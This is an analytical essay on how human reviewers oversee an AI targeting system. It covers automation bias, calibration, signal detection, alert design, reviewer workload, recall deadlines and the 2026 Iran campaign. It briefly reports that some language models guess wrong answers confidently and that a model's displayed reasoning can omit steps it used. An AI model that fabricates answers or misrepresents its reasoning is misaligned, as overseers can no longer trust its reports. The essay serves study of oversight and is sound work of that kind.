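The design of the charts may be part of the reason. If the adviser overlooked rain on a route, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, and a student had to notice its absence. A green border also marked the vehicle that the adviser rated better on each criterion, even when the adviser had miscalculated. Both features may have made it harder to doubt the adviser, but this is a guess because the experiments didn't vary them separately. A simple remedy could be to list every condition reported for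 the route and leave a visible blank beside any that the calculation omitted.

A display can improve decisions overall and still let more wrong nominations through. Suppose six reviewers in the invented review cell fully check all 60 nominations, and a new display makes them more likely to accept each one. They now wrongly reject 5% of right nominations, down from 10%, and catch 70% of wrong ones, down from 80%. The share of correct decisions rises from 89.5% to almost 94%, because right nominations are much more common than wrong ones. Testers who reported only overall accuracy would recommend the display, even though the cell now passes 0.9 wrong nominations an hour, up from 0.6.

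The participants in these experiments were mostly students doing one task on one screen. The 2024 paper notes that studies of experts in more realistic settings, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have generally also found that transparency improves performance. But those findings don't show whether experts are any better than students at catching the errors.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help people check

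The pattern extends well beyond unmanned vehicles. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* cites a meta-analysis of 89 experiments by Sargent and colleagues, in which transparency improved accuracy, speed and awareness but may have increased over-reliance when the model was wrong. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports a 2026 face-matching experiment in which people received the AI's verdict on whether two photographs showed the same person, with or without a similarity score. The score made them rely more on the AI but did little to help them detect its mistakes. Overall, people with the AI did no better than the AI alone.

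The closest evidence on targeting comes from Israel. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real targeting system. Participants tended to be averse to the machine's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations reduced this aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluations. Shereshevsky (2026), a co-author of what appears to be the same research, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve strikes proposed by human intelligence officers than strikes proposed by the software. More detailed information eliminated this difference.

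An explanation can close a gap in approval without improving officers' judgment. It helps when it leads an officer to accept a sound recommendation from the machine, but does harm when it leads the officer to accept an unsound one. An experiment on explanations therefore needs to include both kinds of recommendation and report approval separately for each.

Defenders of explanations have a good reply, which is that many of the tested explanations were the wrong sort. An explanation helps people catch errors if it makes checking easier. "Matches known barracks, similarity 94%" gives the reviewer a reason to agree but nothing to examine. A recent image of the building, shown beside the one used for the database entry, offers no argument, but it may let the reviewer see in seconds that somebody has since painted a hopscotch grid in the yard, a sign that children may now use the building.

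The gain could be large in the review cell. If a side-by-side display cut a full check from six minutes to four without lowering the catch rate, the four reviewers could fully check all 60 nominations an hour.

An Australian experiment loosely supports showing operators the original image. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to watch 12 short video clips and decide whether to shoot a person who approached friendly troops. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were false. Neither true nor false labels made a detectable difference to the decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets were confident in what they could see for themselves. However, an experiment with 81 participants could have missed a small effect,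 and a reviewer who has to judge what goes on inside a building can't simply look.

If recommendations make people less careful, a machine could show its analysis without a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Without a recommendation, students were slightly better at judging whether the displayed information was accurate (94% against 93%), but they chose the right vehicle less often (85% against 89%). The loss was larger than the gain in this task, where the recommendation was right 82.5% of the time, but the reverse might be true for a less reliable machine.

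Tatasciore and colleagues found that students who could choose when to see a fuller display explaining the advice made no better use of it. They chose the fuller display on 41% of missions, more often when a mission looked difficult but no more often when a mistake would cost them a larger part of their bonus. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of human-AI teams, concludes that explanations work better when a concrete need triggers them, such as low confidence or a high-risk action, than when they run all the time. Together, these findings favor a system that shows the evidence automatically when the stakes are high, since operators may not ask for it.

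### What a nomination should carry

Each nomination should reach the review cell with a few items that make it easy to check. The entries in the middle column are invented.

| Item | Example | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One drone image and one database entry; a second database copied the first | Recognize that two agreeing records are really one |
| Age of data | Image: 3 hours. Database entry: 9 years | See that a fresh picture rests on an old label |
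| Last human check | An analyst confirmed the building's use 7 years ago | Decide whether to ask the record's owner |
| Missing evidence | No daytime images; nobody has looked for civilians | Tell "searched and found nothing" from "never searched" |
| Rival explanations | Barracks, school or empty building | Look for the observation that would separate them |
| Operating boundaries | Haze: no test results for this camera in haze | Disregard the confidence figure and check fully |

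A nomination combines many facts, so the age line has to show the age of the oldest one the conclusion depends on. A three-hour-old picture shows that a building is standing, but it doesn't show whether the building is still a barracks. That kind of fact had apparently gone out of date at Minab.

Missing evidence is harder to display than existing evidence because software typically lists the data it has. "No civilians observed" could mean that a drone watched the street for six hours, or that nobody pointed a camera at it. Operators can tell which is true only if the system records searches as well as findings, and many databases have no field for searches.

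One reason to show rival explanations is to guard against deception. An enemy's plywood missile launcher can lead the classifier to report a real one with high confidence. If the screen lists "decoy" as a possibility, along with the signs that would expose it (no heat from the engine, no tracks behind the wheels), the reviewer knows what to look for. The alternatives must be specific to the case, though. If the machine adds "possible decoy" to every vehicle, reviewers will soon stop reading it.

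Showing all six lines for each of 60 nominations an hour would give operators 360 lines to read every hour. The first screen could therefore show only the oldest fact, any gap in the evidence and any boundary warning, with the rest one click away.

### Confidence figures

Many systems also attach a probability to each output. These probabilities are *calibrated* if they match results over many cases. For example, about 90% of the outputs marked 90% likely should be correct. Testers can check this by grouping outputs with similar probabilities and counting how many in each group were correct.

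A system can pass that check and still mislead people. Suppose the machine in the review cell marks every nomination as 95% likely to be right, and testers examine 1,000 of them:

| Weather | Nominations marked 95% | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 780 | 97.5% |
| Bad | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The machine is perfectly calibrated on average, but it is slightly underconfident in clear weather, and in bad weather 15% of its nominations are wrong, three times as many as the figure implies. In an hour of haze, reviewers would receive nine wrong nominations where they had learned to expect three. Even six reviewers doing full checks would let through 1.8 of the nine, assuming they checked as well in haze as in sunshine. They probably wouldn't, since they look at the same blurred pictures.

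Testers could solve this by measuring calibration separately for each condition and displaying the figure for the present one, but only where they have enough test cases. If they had only 20 nominations from bad weather, and three were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Once the results are also divided by camera type, terrain and season, most combinations will have few test cases or none. For those, a percentage would mislead operators, so the display should show only a note that the machine has had little or no testing in such conditions.

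Calibration also says nothing about whether the figures help anyone choose what to check. A machine that marks everything 95% gives the cell no reason to look at one nomination before another. Suppose instead that it marks 50 of the hourly 60 as 99% likely and the other ten as 75%, and that both figures are accurate. There are still three wrong nominations an hour on average, but 2.5 of them are now among the ten. If the four reviewers spend their 40 full checks on those ten first and glance at whatever they can't reach, they let through about 0.7 wrong nominations an hour. If they pick their 40 at random, they let through 1.2. (This assumes that doubtful nominations are no harder to check than the others, which is generous.)

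People respond to such figures, but this may not help. In the 2024 experiment with 131 students, about half also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60%. On the less certain missions, these students rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, so the labels brought no overall gain.

An older study of airline-style icing decisions, by McGuirl and Sarter, had a better result. Pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less prone to follow wrong advice. The paper on the students gives a likely reason for the difference. In the pilots' experiment, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot who always did the opposite would usually be correct. When such advice is right 60% of the time, the same habit rejects more right advice than wrong. Operators should therefore examine low-confidence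 advice more closely, and the cell's procedures have to leave time for this.

The Department of Defense testing guidebook lists "calibrated trust" among the things to examine during development, meaning that operators should trust the system only as much as its reliability warrants. An accurate percentage on the screen can help with that, but the students had one and gained nothing from it.

### Warnings that people act on

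The display should warn reviewers when conditions leave the operating boundaries. Some of these warnings need no AI, because a simple rule can detect that a video feed is 40 minutes old, that a link has dropped, or that the camera is over a region where nobody tested the classifier. A new kind of deception is much harder to detect, because the software would have to recognize that something is wrong with a picture that looks ordinary. The absence of warnings therefore doesn't mean that all is well, and the display shouldn't show a green light that suggests it does.

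Making an alert more sensitive can leave the review cell less safe, though designers are tempted to do it. Suppose an alert flags 90% of wrong nominations and, by mistake, 10% of right ones. Reviewers get about eight alerts an hour, and roughly one in three points to a real error. If engineers make the alert more sensitive, so that it flags 95% of wrong nominations but also 30% of right ones, reviewers get 20 alerts an hour and only one in seven is real. They may then learn that alerts are usually false and start ignoring them, including the real ones. Chen and colleagues likewise identify frequent false alarms as the most likely reason for people to stop using an automated aid.

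Graded alarms can help operators. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites experiments in which alarms with a middle setting, such as "potentially too high", worked better than alarms that were only on or off. The participants had to do another task at the same time, as reviewers with a growing queue effectively do.

A warning may not change what people do. If a reviewer can dismiss it with one click, the log will record only that they acknowledged it. Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to work either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the software told participants to take their time and check the display when it detected that their trust was inappropriate, but their use of the advice didn't become more accurate.

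A better acknowledgment would require something that the reviewer can learn only by looking, such as marking on the newest image the feature that identifies the building. Gegoff and colleagues came close to this when they asked students, after each mission, whether the displayed information was accurate. Most of it was, but students answered correctly 93% or 94% of the time, well above what they would have scored by always answering yes. The only group that wasn't asked the question also saw none of the extra information, so we can't tell from the experiment whether asking improved anyone's choices. Any required step can also become automatic.

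For the few conditions that matter most, the machine should hold the nomination until someone supplies new evidence or a second reviewer agrees. Every hold delays the decision, which is a reason to keep the list of these conditions short and to show lesser doubts as notes on the screen.

### Fluent text

Language models, the software behind chatbots, make uncertainty harder to see than classifiers do, because a classifier can at least show a confidence score beside the box it draws. If an officer asks a chatbot to summarize what is known about a compound, the answer may include the sentence "The site houses a battalion headquarters." That sentence reads the same whether it is based on three reports from last week, one informant's remark from four years ago, or nothing. Asking the model to write "probably" where appropriate only partly solves this, because it can produce the word without a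 measured probability to support it.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Its AA-Omniscience test reports guesses as a share of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) puts that share at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The difference in effort settings may explain part of the gap.

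If two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, one with a guessing rate of 59% also gives about 18 wrong answers and leaves 12 blank, while one with a rate of 4% gives about one wrong answer and leaves 29 blank. A test that counted only correct answers would score them equally. The second is far safer for an intelligence staff, because they know to look for an answer when the model leaves a blank, but not when it gives a wrong one.

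These questions are about general knowledge, and a military tool that answers from a set of files may behave differently. Buyers can check by asking it questions that the files don't answer and counting how often it answers anyway. The tool should also link each statement to its source passage and mark its own inferences. Reviewers still have to open some of the links, since a real passage may not support the statement linked to it. Some models also display their reasoning, but the display is an incomplete guide to what a model does because it can leave out steps the model used to reach its answer.

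## Why people accept wrong advice and reject right advice

Source links and recent photographs help only if the reviewer opens them and believes what she finds, even when it contradicts the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of searching for evidence oneself. In an extreme case, the reviewer sees a playground in the newest image but still approves the building because the machine labeled it a barracks. *Complacency* is reduced checking of a usually reliable system, as when she no longer opens the image. *Disuse*, which many researchers call algorithm aversion, is the rejection of good advice. For example, she might reject a correctly identified missile launcher because the machine was wrong about another one last week.

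Automation bias and complacency can both appear in the log as a passed nomination, but they need different remedies. A sharper image doesn't help a reviewer who is too complacent to open it, and requiring her to open it does little if automation bias leads her to trust the label over what she sees.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) adds an earlier problem, that a filter may remove alternatives before anyone looks, whereas in automation bias the commander can see them but discounts them. The invented machine, for example, screens out 540 objects each hour.

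### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory treats people's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones separately from their tendency to reject outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker's *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* uses the theory as a general model of oversight, which they define as detecting errors reliably and intervening effectively.

Suppose that each check leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Wrong nominations arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, because some wrong nominations look fine and some right ones look odd. *Sensitivity*, written d', is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion* is the amount of suspicion at which she rejects. Testers can calculate sensitivity from two rates:

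d' = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A full check in the review cell catches 80% of wrong nominations and rejects 10% of right ones, which gives a d' of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1.

Now suppose that after some good months the reviewers do the same checks but need more suspicion before they reject. Their catch rate falls to 50%. If d' is still 2.1, z(false rejection rate) must be −2.1, which corresponds to about 2%. The table compares these reviewers with others, assuming that the cell has enough staff to treat all 60 nominations the same way. (The 2% for glances is another invented figure.)

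| Reviewers | Catch rate | False rejections | d' | Agreement with the machine | Wrong nominations passed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check, wary | 95% | 32% | 2.1 | 65% | 0.15 |
| Full check, as specified | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 86.5% | 0.6 |
| Full check, trusting | 50% | 2% | 2.1 | 96% | 1.5 |
| Glance only | 20% | 2% | 1.2 | 97% | 2.4 |

As the reviewers come to trust the machine, their agreement with it rises from 86.5% to 96%, and their share of correct decisions rises from 89.5% to 96%. Planners stop complaining about lost targets, but the share of the machine's errors that reviewers miss rises from 20% to 50%. The hypothetical display in the discussion of transparency, which moved the cell to a 70% catch rate and 5% false rejections, had much the same effect. The display gave a d' of about 2.2, so it hardly improved the reviewers' ability to tell right advice from wrong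 and mostly made them more willing to agree.

Reviewers who trust the advice and reviewers who only glance at the evidence have almost the same rates of agreement and false rejection. To catch more wrong advice, the trusting reviewers could act on less suspicion, since they already have the evidence, but the glancing ones would have to start looking at it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes evaluations based on accuracy and agreement because they can't reveal whether a design has changed how much evidence users require.

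The model simplifies by putting all suspicion on one scale. A reviewer may be excellent at spotting mislabeled trucks but poor at spotting outdated records, so testers should calculate d' for each type of error. Growing trust probably also lowers d' as well as shifting the criterion, because people who expect to find nothing tend to look less carefully.

### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

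A reviewer who rejects few nominations may be responding sensibly to the odds. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people work with AI, gives the rule for the best criterion. In the cell's terms, she should reject when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong nomination as from a right one, where

β = (right nominations ÷ wrong nominations) × (cost of rejecting a right one ÷ cost of passing a wrong one)

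Each cost here is the difference in value between the correct decision and the mistake. The cell receives 19 right nominations for every wrong one. If both mistakes cost the same, β is 19, and a reviewer with a d' of 2.1 would do best with a threshold that catches only 37% of wrong nominations and rejects fewer than 1% of right ones. The specified full check, which catches 80% of wrong nominations and rejects 10% of right ones, is the best setting only if passing a wrong nomination costs about 12 times as much as rejecting a right one. Once the catch rate has drifted to 50%, the reviewers are acting as though passing a wrong nomination costs only twice as much. Commanders have not been asked what ratio they would accept, but few would endorse this one if a wrong nomination might be a school.

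As the machine improves, the best criterion shifts further toward accepting its nominations. If only 1% of nominations were wrong and the two errors were still weighted 12 to 1, the best catch rate would fall to about 53%. The cell would still pass fewer wrong nominations, about 0.3 an hour instead of 0.6. A falling catch rate therefore does not prove that the cell has become complacent, but it does mean that the human check contributes less than its designers may have promised.

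Reviewers who learn from the complaints they receive will also learn to reject less. Six reviewers doing full checks reject about eight nominations an hour, but 5.7 of those nominations are correct, so 70% of the rejections are mistakes. If only 1% of nominations were wrong, more than 90% of rejections would be mistakes. Planners will notice a missing target quickly, whereas a wrongly passed building may come to light only after a strike, or never.

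The rarity of errors also affects attention. If about 5% of nominations are wrong, a reviewer who completes ten full checks an hour meets a wrong one about once every two hours. If errors fall to 1%, that becomes about once every ten hours. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

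Career concerns can also shift the criterion for accepting advice. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* points out that commanders who overrule the machine and turn out to be wrong may look negligent, while those who follow it can say that they used the most advanced tool available. The reviewer is then partly weighing consequences for her own career, which a display can't change.

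### Experiments with civilians, cadets and soldiers

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right.

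The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. But the switching rate counts changes from wrong to right the same as changes from right to wrong, so the fall to 16% could reflect either better judgment or stubbornness. In support of their interpretation, among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that went from wrong to right rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

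The percentages are a poor guide to how a military staff would behave. Participants were nearly guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would have given 2.5. The advice was also wrong about as often as it was right, whereas the review cell's machine is wrong 5% of the time. Finally, everyone answered before seeing the advice, a proposed remedy for automation bias, but most real systems show the machine's answer first.

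Later work by Horowitz and Kahn suggests that the people who do this job may behave differently from the public, though the two had earlier seen no reason to expect this. In May 2025, they and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. When the AI's advice was wrong and participants could see enough to check it, cadets had a predicted 8.3% chance of following it (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%).

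This large difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which were much higher for the cadets (77%) than for the civilians (52%). The difference doesn't show that military training was the cause, because the Army selects its cadets and they took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected right advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials. These figures are probably a poor measure of disuse. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice, so it must include many in which the AI confirmed a right first answer. A cadet who kept that answer would count as having rejected good advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree.

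*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found that Israeli military personnel in targeting experiments were averse to the machine's recommendations. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in what appears to be the same research, and calls it "a single study with clear limitations". In signal detection terms, the personnel applied a stricter criterion for accepting advice from the software than from intelligence officers. That might be disuse or sensible caution about software they had less reason to trust. To tell which, researchers would need to use cases with known right answers and count the bad strikes that the extra caution stopped.

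People's confidence in their own judgment may also affect whether they accept advice, as the Australian experiment with labeled video clips suggested. A National Intelligence University monograph (2023) found that self-described experts engaged only reluctantly with more sophisticated algorithms.

None of these results suggests that military personnel routinely accept whatever a machine proposes. But complacency develops over weeks of working with a machine that is almost always right, and a short survey can't reproduce that. Cadets made ten decisions in the West Point survey, and the median cadet finished it in 12 minutes.

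### When the machine does more of the work

A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues bears more directly on complacency. It pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A machine counted as more automated if it took over later stages of the work, such as choosing an action, or did more within a stage. For each experiment, the team calculated a rank correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the degree of automation and the outcome, and then averaged these correlations.

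When the automation worked, more of it was associated with better performance (0.51). When it broke down and people had to do the task themselves, more automation was associated with worse performance (−0.34) and, more generally, with poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29). The harm was most likely when automation moved from helping people analyze information to helping them choose what to do. The review cell is close to that boundary, because labeling objects and laying out records supports analysis, but sending a nomination already suggests a choice.

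The figure for breakdowns comes from only nine of the experiments, and it measures how well people resumed a task by hand, not whether they noticed one wrong recommendation among 20. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the 18 experiments don't support any conclusions about complex work. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a simulated air traffic control task, where people with less automation were faster to resolve conflicts that the automation missed. The direction of the effect is credible, but designers shouldn't assume it would be the same size in a targeting cell.

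### Measuring good reliance

Agreement rates can't show whether people rely on advice appropriately, because the reviewers in the table who only glance agree most often. Trust surveys can't show this either, because they measure beliefs rather than behavior. In the West Point comparison, average trust in AI was 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians on a scale from 0 to 1, but the civilians were twice as likely to follow wrong advice. Individual trust scores didn't predict who would follow it either.

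*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses two measures that do separate good reliance from bad. Both require people to answer before they see the advice, and both use only cases where the answer and the advice differ:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person doesn't switch.

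Suppose an analyst is right 80% of the time alone and a machine is right 95% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right in 76% of cases, only the machine in 19%, only the analyst in 4%, and neither in 1%. If the analyst accepts the machine's advice in 80% of the cases where only it is right, and rejects it in half of the cases where only she is right, the formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a team accuracy of 76% + (0.8 × 19%) + (0.5 × 4%), or 93.2%, which is worse than the machine alone. The team loses 3.8 percentage points when she rejects good advice and gains only 2 when she rejects bad advice, because she has many more chances to reject good advice than bad. The conclusion could reverse if accepting bad advice did far more harm than rejecting good advice.

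In a working cell, where reviewers see the nomination first, testers can measure the catch rate and the false rejection rate using cases with known answers. They need enough cases in which the nomination is wrong. If a reviewer catches three out of three, d' can't be calculated, because z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard correction that adds half a case to the hits and one to the total, giving 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. With this correction d' can be calculated, but three cases are still too few to tell whether the reviewer is good or lucky.

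### Remedies and what they cost

**Training on failures.** Practicing on cases where the machine was wrong could improve reviewers' sensitivity by showing them what errors look like, such as an old record with a recent edit date. Seeing the machine fail could also make them more willing to reject its advice, but this second effect may not last. If the machine is wrong in a third of the practice cases but only 5% of the live ones, reviewers could relax again after a few weeks of seeing few errors. The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but it can't be used to estimate how much such training would help. A two-hour session for all four reviewers takes as long as 80 full checks, so monthly sessions would be practical but not daily ones.

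*Beyond AI advice* favors collecting the person's and the machine's judgments independently and then combining them, and reports higher accuracy than when people receive AI advice. This is difficult in the review cell because it receives only objects that the machine has nominated. Even if the software hides the label, the reviewer knows that the machine considers the object a target. To make her judgment independent, the cell would have to mix in objects that the machine had screened out. Adding 20 of these an hour would take two more reviewers. It would also be the only way the cell regularly sees what the filter removes, which might justify the extra staff for a sample of the work. The cell also needs a rule for resolving disagreements, or a busy reviewer may defer to the machine.

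**Forced checks.** The marking step proposed earlier for warnings could apply to every decision. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about the output and verify it independently. However, the extra step leaves less time for other nominations. When four reviewers do 40 full checks an hour and glance at the other 20 nominations, the cell passes 1.2 wrong nominations an hour. If a forced step lengthens each check from six minutes to seven, the reviewers complete only 34 and glance at 26. The catch rate of a full check would have to rise from 80% to 90% just to keep the total at 1.2.

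Suppose two people check each nomination independently, and each misses 20% of wrong nominations and rejects 10% of right ones. If either can reject a nomination, together they catch 96% of wrong ones but also reject 19% of right ones. If both must agree to reject it, they catch 64% of wrong ones and reject 1% of right ones. Under either rule, adding the second reviewer raises d', a measure of how well the cell distinguishes right nominations from wrong ones, to between 2.6 and 2.7. Letting either person reject means losing more right nominations, while requiring agreement means accepting more wrong ones.

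Checking every nomination twice would take 12 reviewers. The existing four could double-check only 20 an hour and would have to glance at the other 40. They would pass about 1.6 wrong nominations an hour, up from 1.2 with single checks. Reserving the second check for the five gravest nominations each hour is more sensible. The cell would pass slightly more errors overall than with single checks, about 1.3 an hour, but four-fifths fewer among those five.

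This arithmetic assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes, which they don't if they look at the same display. Suppose that 10% of wrong nominations come from outdated records that look normal on the screen. No reviewer catches these, and each catches about 89% of the rest, so each still catches 80% overall. Adding a second reviewer now raises the overall catch rate to 89% instead of 96%, and no number of reviewers could raise it above 90%. The second reviewer may also check less carefully if she can see that the first has passed the nomination, and so may the first if he knows that someone will check after him.

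The cell should therefore hide the first verdict and give the second reviewer a different source, such as imagery from another sensor or a call to the unit that maintains the record. The call may take longer than six minutes, but it can expose an outdated entry that both reviewers would have accepted.

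## Whether there is time to review and intervene

A call to the unit that keeps a record can expose a mistake, but only if somebody answers before the launch. To stop a wrong action, people have to notice that something is off, work out what it is, decide to stop, and get the order to whoever can carry it out. They succeed only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until nobody can undo the action

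with both sides counted from the first sign of trouble.

Suppose a reviewer in the invented cell approves a building as a target and the planners schedule a missile for it. Fifteen minutes before launch, a new image arrives that shows a playground. The reviewer is busy with another full check and sees the image only when she finishes, up to six minutes later. She then takes six minutes to do a full check of the new image, her supervisor takes two to agree, and the recall takes three to reach the ship through the planners. The whole process takes 11 to 17 minutes, or 14 on average.

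On average, then, the recall arrives a minute before the launch. But it comes too late one time in three, when the image arrives with more than four minutes left on her current check. Testers who reported only the average would approve this cell. They should report how often people finish in time and how long the slowest cases take. Those figures also support a different remedy. Getting the recall to the ship a minute sooner would still leave one case in six too late, whereas an alert that interrupted her check would bring every case down to 11 minutes.

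An average intervention time leaves out reviewers who never notice the problem, because they have no reaction time. If testers stage 20 strikes that should be stopped, and reviewers stop 15 in ten minutes each but miss the other five, the average is ten minutes even though a quarter of the strikes went ahead. Testers should count the misses as failures to meet the deadline. Delays also tend to occur at several steps in the same case. For example, a bad link delays the image, makes it harder to read and then delays the recall.

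The deadline for intervening can also move. When a staff took two days to plan a strike, the delay left time for a late objection, though nobody had designed it as a safeguard. Software that cuts planning to minutes removes that time, even if the reviewers work as before. Under a veto arrangement the deadline is earlier still, because the machine proceeds when the veto period ends. Reviewers often can't know how long they have, so the display should show the time left for a recall.

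### When nominations outnumber checks

When the cell receives 60 nominations an hour, three of which are wrong, its four reviewers pass an average of 1.2 wrong ones. They miss 0.4 among the 40 nominations they check fully and 0.8 among the 20 they only glance at.

At 120 nominations an hour, the reviewers still check 40 fully and still miss, on average, 0.4 wrong nominations among them. They glance at the other 80, which contain four wrong nominations, and miss 3.2. The cell therefore passes 3.6 of the six wrong nominations each hour, three times as many as at 60 an hour.

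| Nominations an hour | Full checks | Glances | Wrong nominations | Wrong ones passed | Share of wrong ones passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 3 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 120 | 40 | 80 | 6 | 3.6 | 60% |
| 240 | 40 | 200 | 12 | 8.4 | 70% |

At rates up to 40 nominations an hour, every 100 extra nominations add one wrong nomination to those the cell passes, but above that rate they add four. The machine is 95% accurate in every row, so testing the machine alone would show no difference between the rows.

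The reviewers could take the time to review each nomination properly and let the queue grow. If 60 nominations arrived an hour, the queue would grow by 20 an hour, and after an eight-hour shift 160 would be waiting, which is four hours' work. The evidence for the last one would be four hours older by the time anyone reviewed it. That delay might be acceptable for a bunker, but not for a truck, which could have moved.

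A better approach is to limit what the machine sends:

maximum nominations an hour = reviewers on duty × (60 ÷ minutes per full check) × share of capacity the cell plans to use

Four reviewers who take six minutes per check can handle at most 40 nominations an hour. The cell should plan for fewer, because nominations come in bunches. If they arrive at random, queueing theory gives an average wait of about 1.6 minutes at 30 an hour, 6 minutes at 36 and 13 minutes at 38. At 40, the queue grows without limit. Planning to use 80% of capacity gives a limit of 32 an hour.

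The written requirement might be that the machine sends at most eight nominations an hour for each reviewer on duty, lowers the total limit within a minute when a reviewer logs out, and records every nomination it holds back. Testers can check this by having a reviewer log out during a test.

Even a limit of 40 nominations an hour would exclude many right ones. The cell would pass about 34 right nominations an hour, compared with about 53 if it took all 60 and glanced at 20 of them. It would lose 19 right nominations to keep out 0.8 wrong ones, or about 23 right nominations for each wrong one. A commander who would lose those targets for good might reasonably refuse the limit. Much less is lost if the targets can wait for a quieter night or a larger staff, so limits suit buildings better than vehicles, which can move.

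The cell can also choose which nominations get the full checks. Accurate confidence figures would help reviewers find the nominations most likely to be wrong, but reviewers should also consider how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose 15 of the 60 nominations each hour are buildings in towns, the rest are vehicles in open country, and 5% of each are wrong. If the reviewers fully check every building and spend their other 25 checks on vehicles, they still pass 1.2 wrong nominations an hour, the same as if they chose at random, but only 0.15 of those are buildings instead of 0.3. At 180 nominations an hour, they could not fully check every building, because there would be 45 buildings and the cell can do only 40 full checks.

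A serious weakness of sorting by risk is that the machine has to rely on what the file contains. If the file lists a school as a barracks, a rule that puts schools first will skip it. The time since anyone last verified the building is a safer guide, because a wrong label doesn't change it. The cell should also fully check a few nominations picked at random from the low-risk pile. Otherwise it may never find out that the sorting is wrong.

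### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began their air campaign on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defense targets. One target can take several missiles, so this is not a count of missiles fired.

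US forces used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Klare writes that commanders could use it to list targets by type and rank them, and that after a strike it could process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Elsewhere in the same testimony, he says the time needed to synchronize targeting fell "from weeks to hours". He doesn't say when either interval starts or ends, and neither figure shows how long a person looked at a target.

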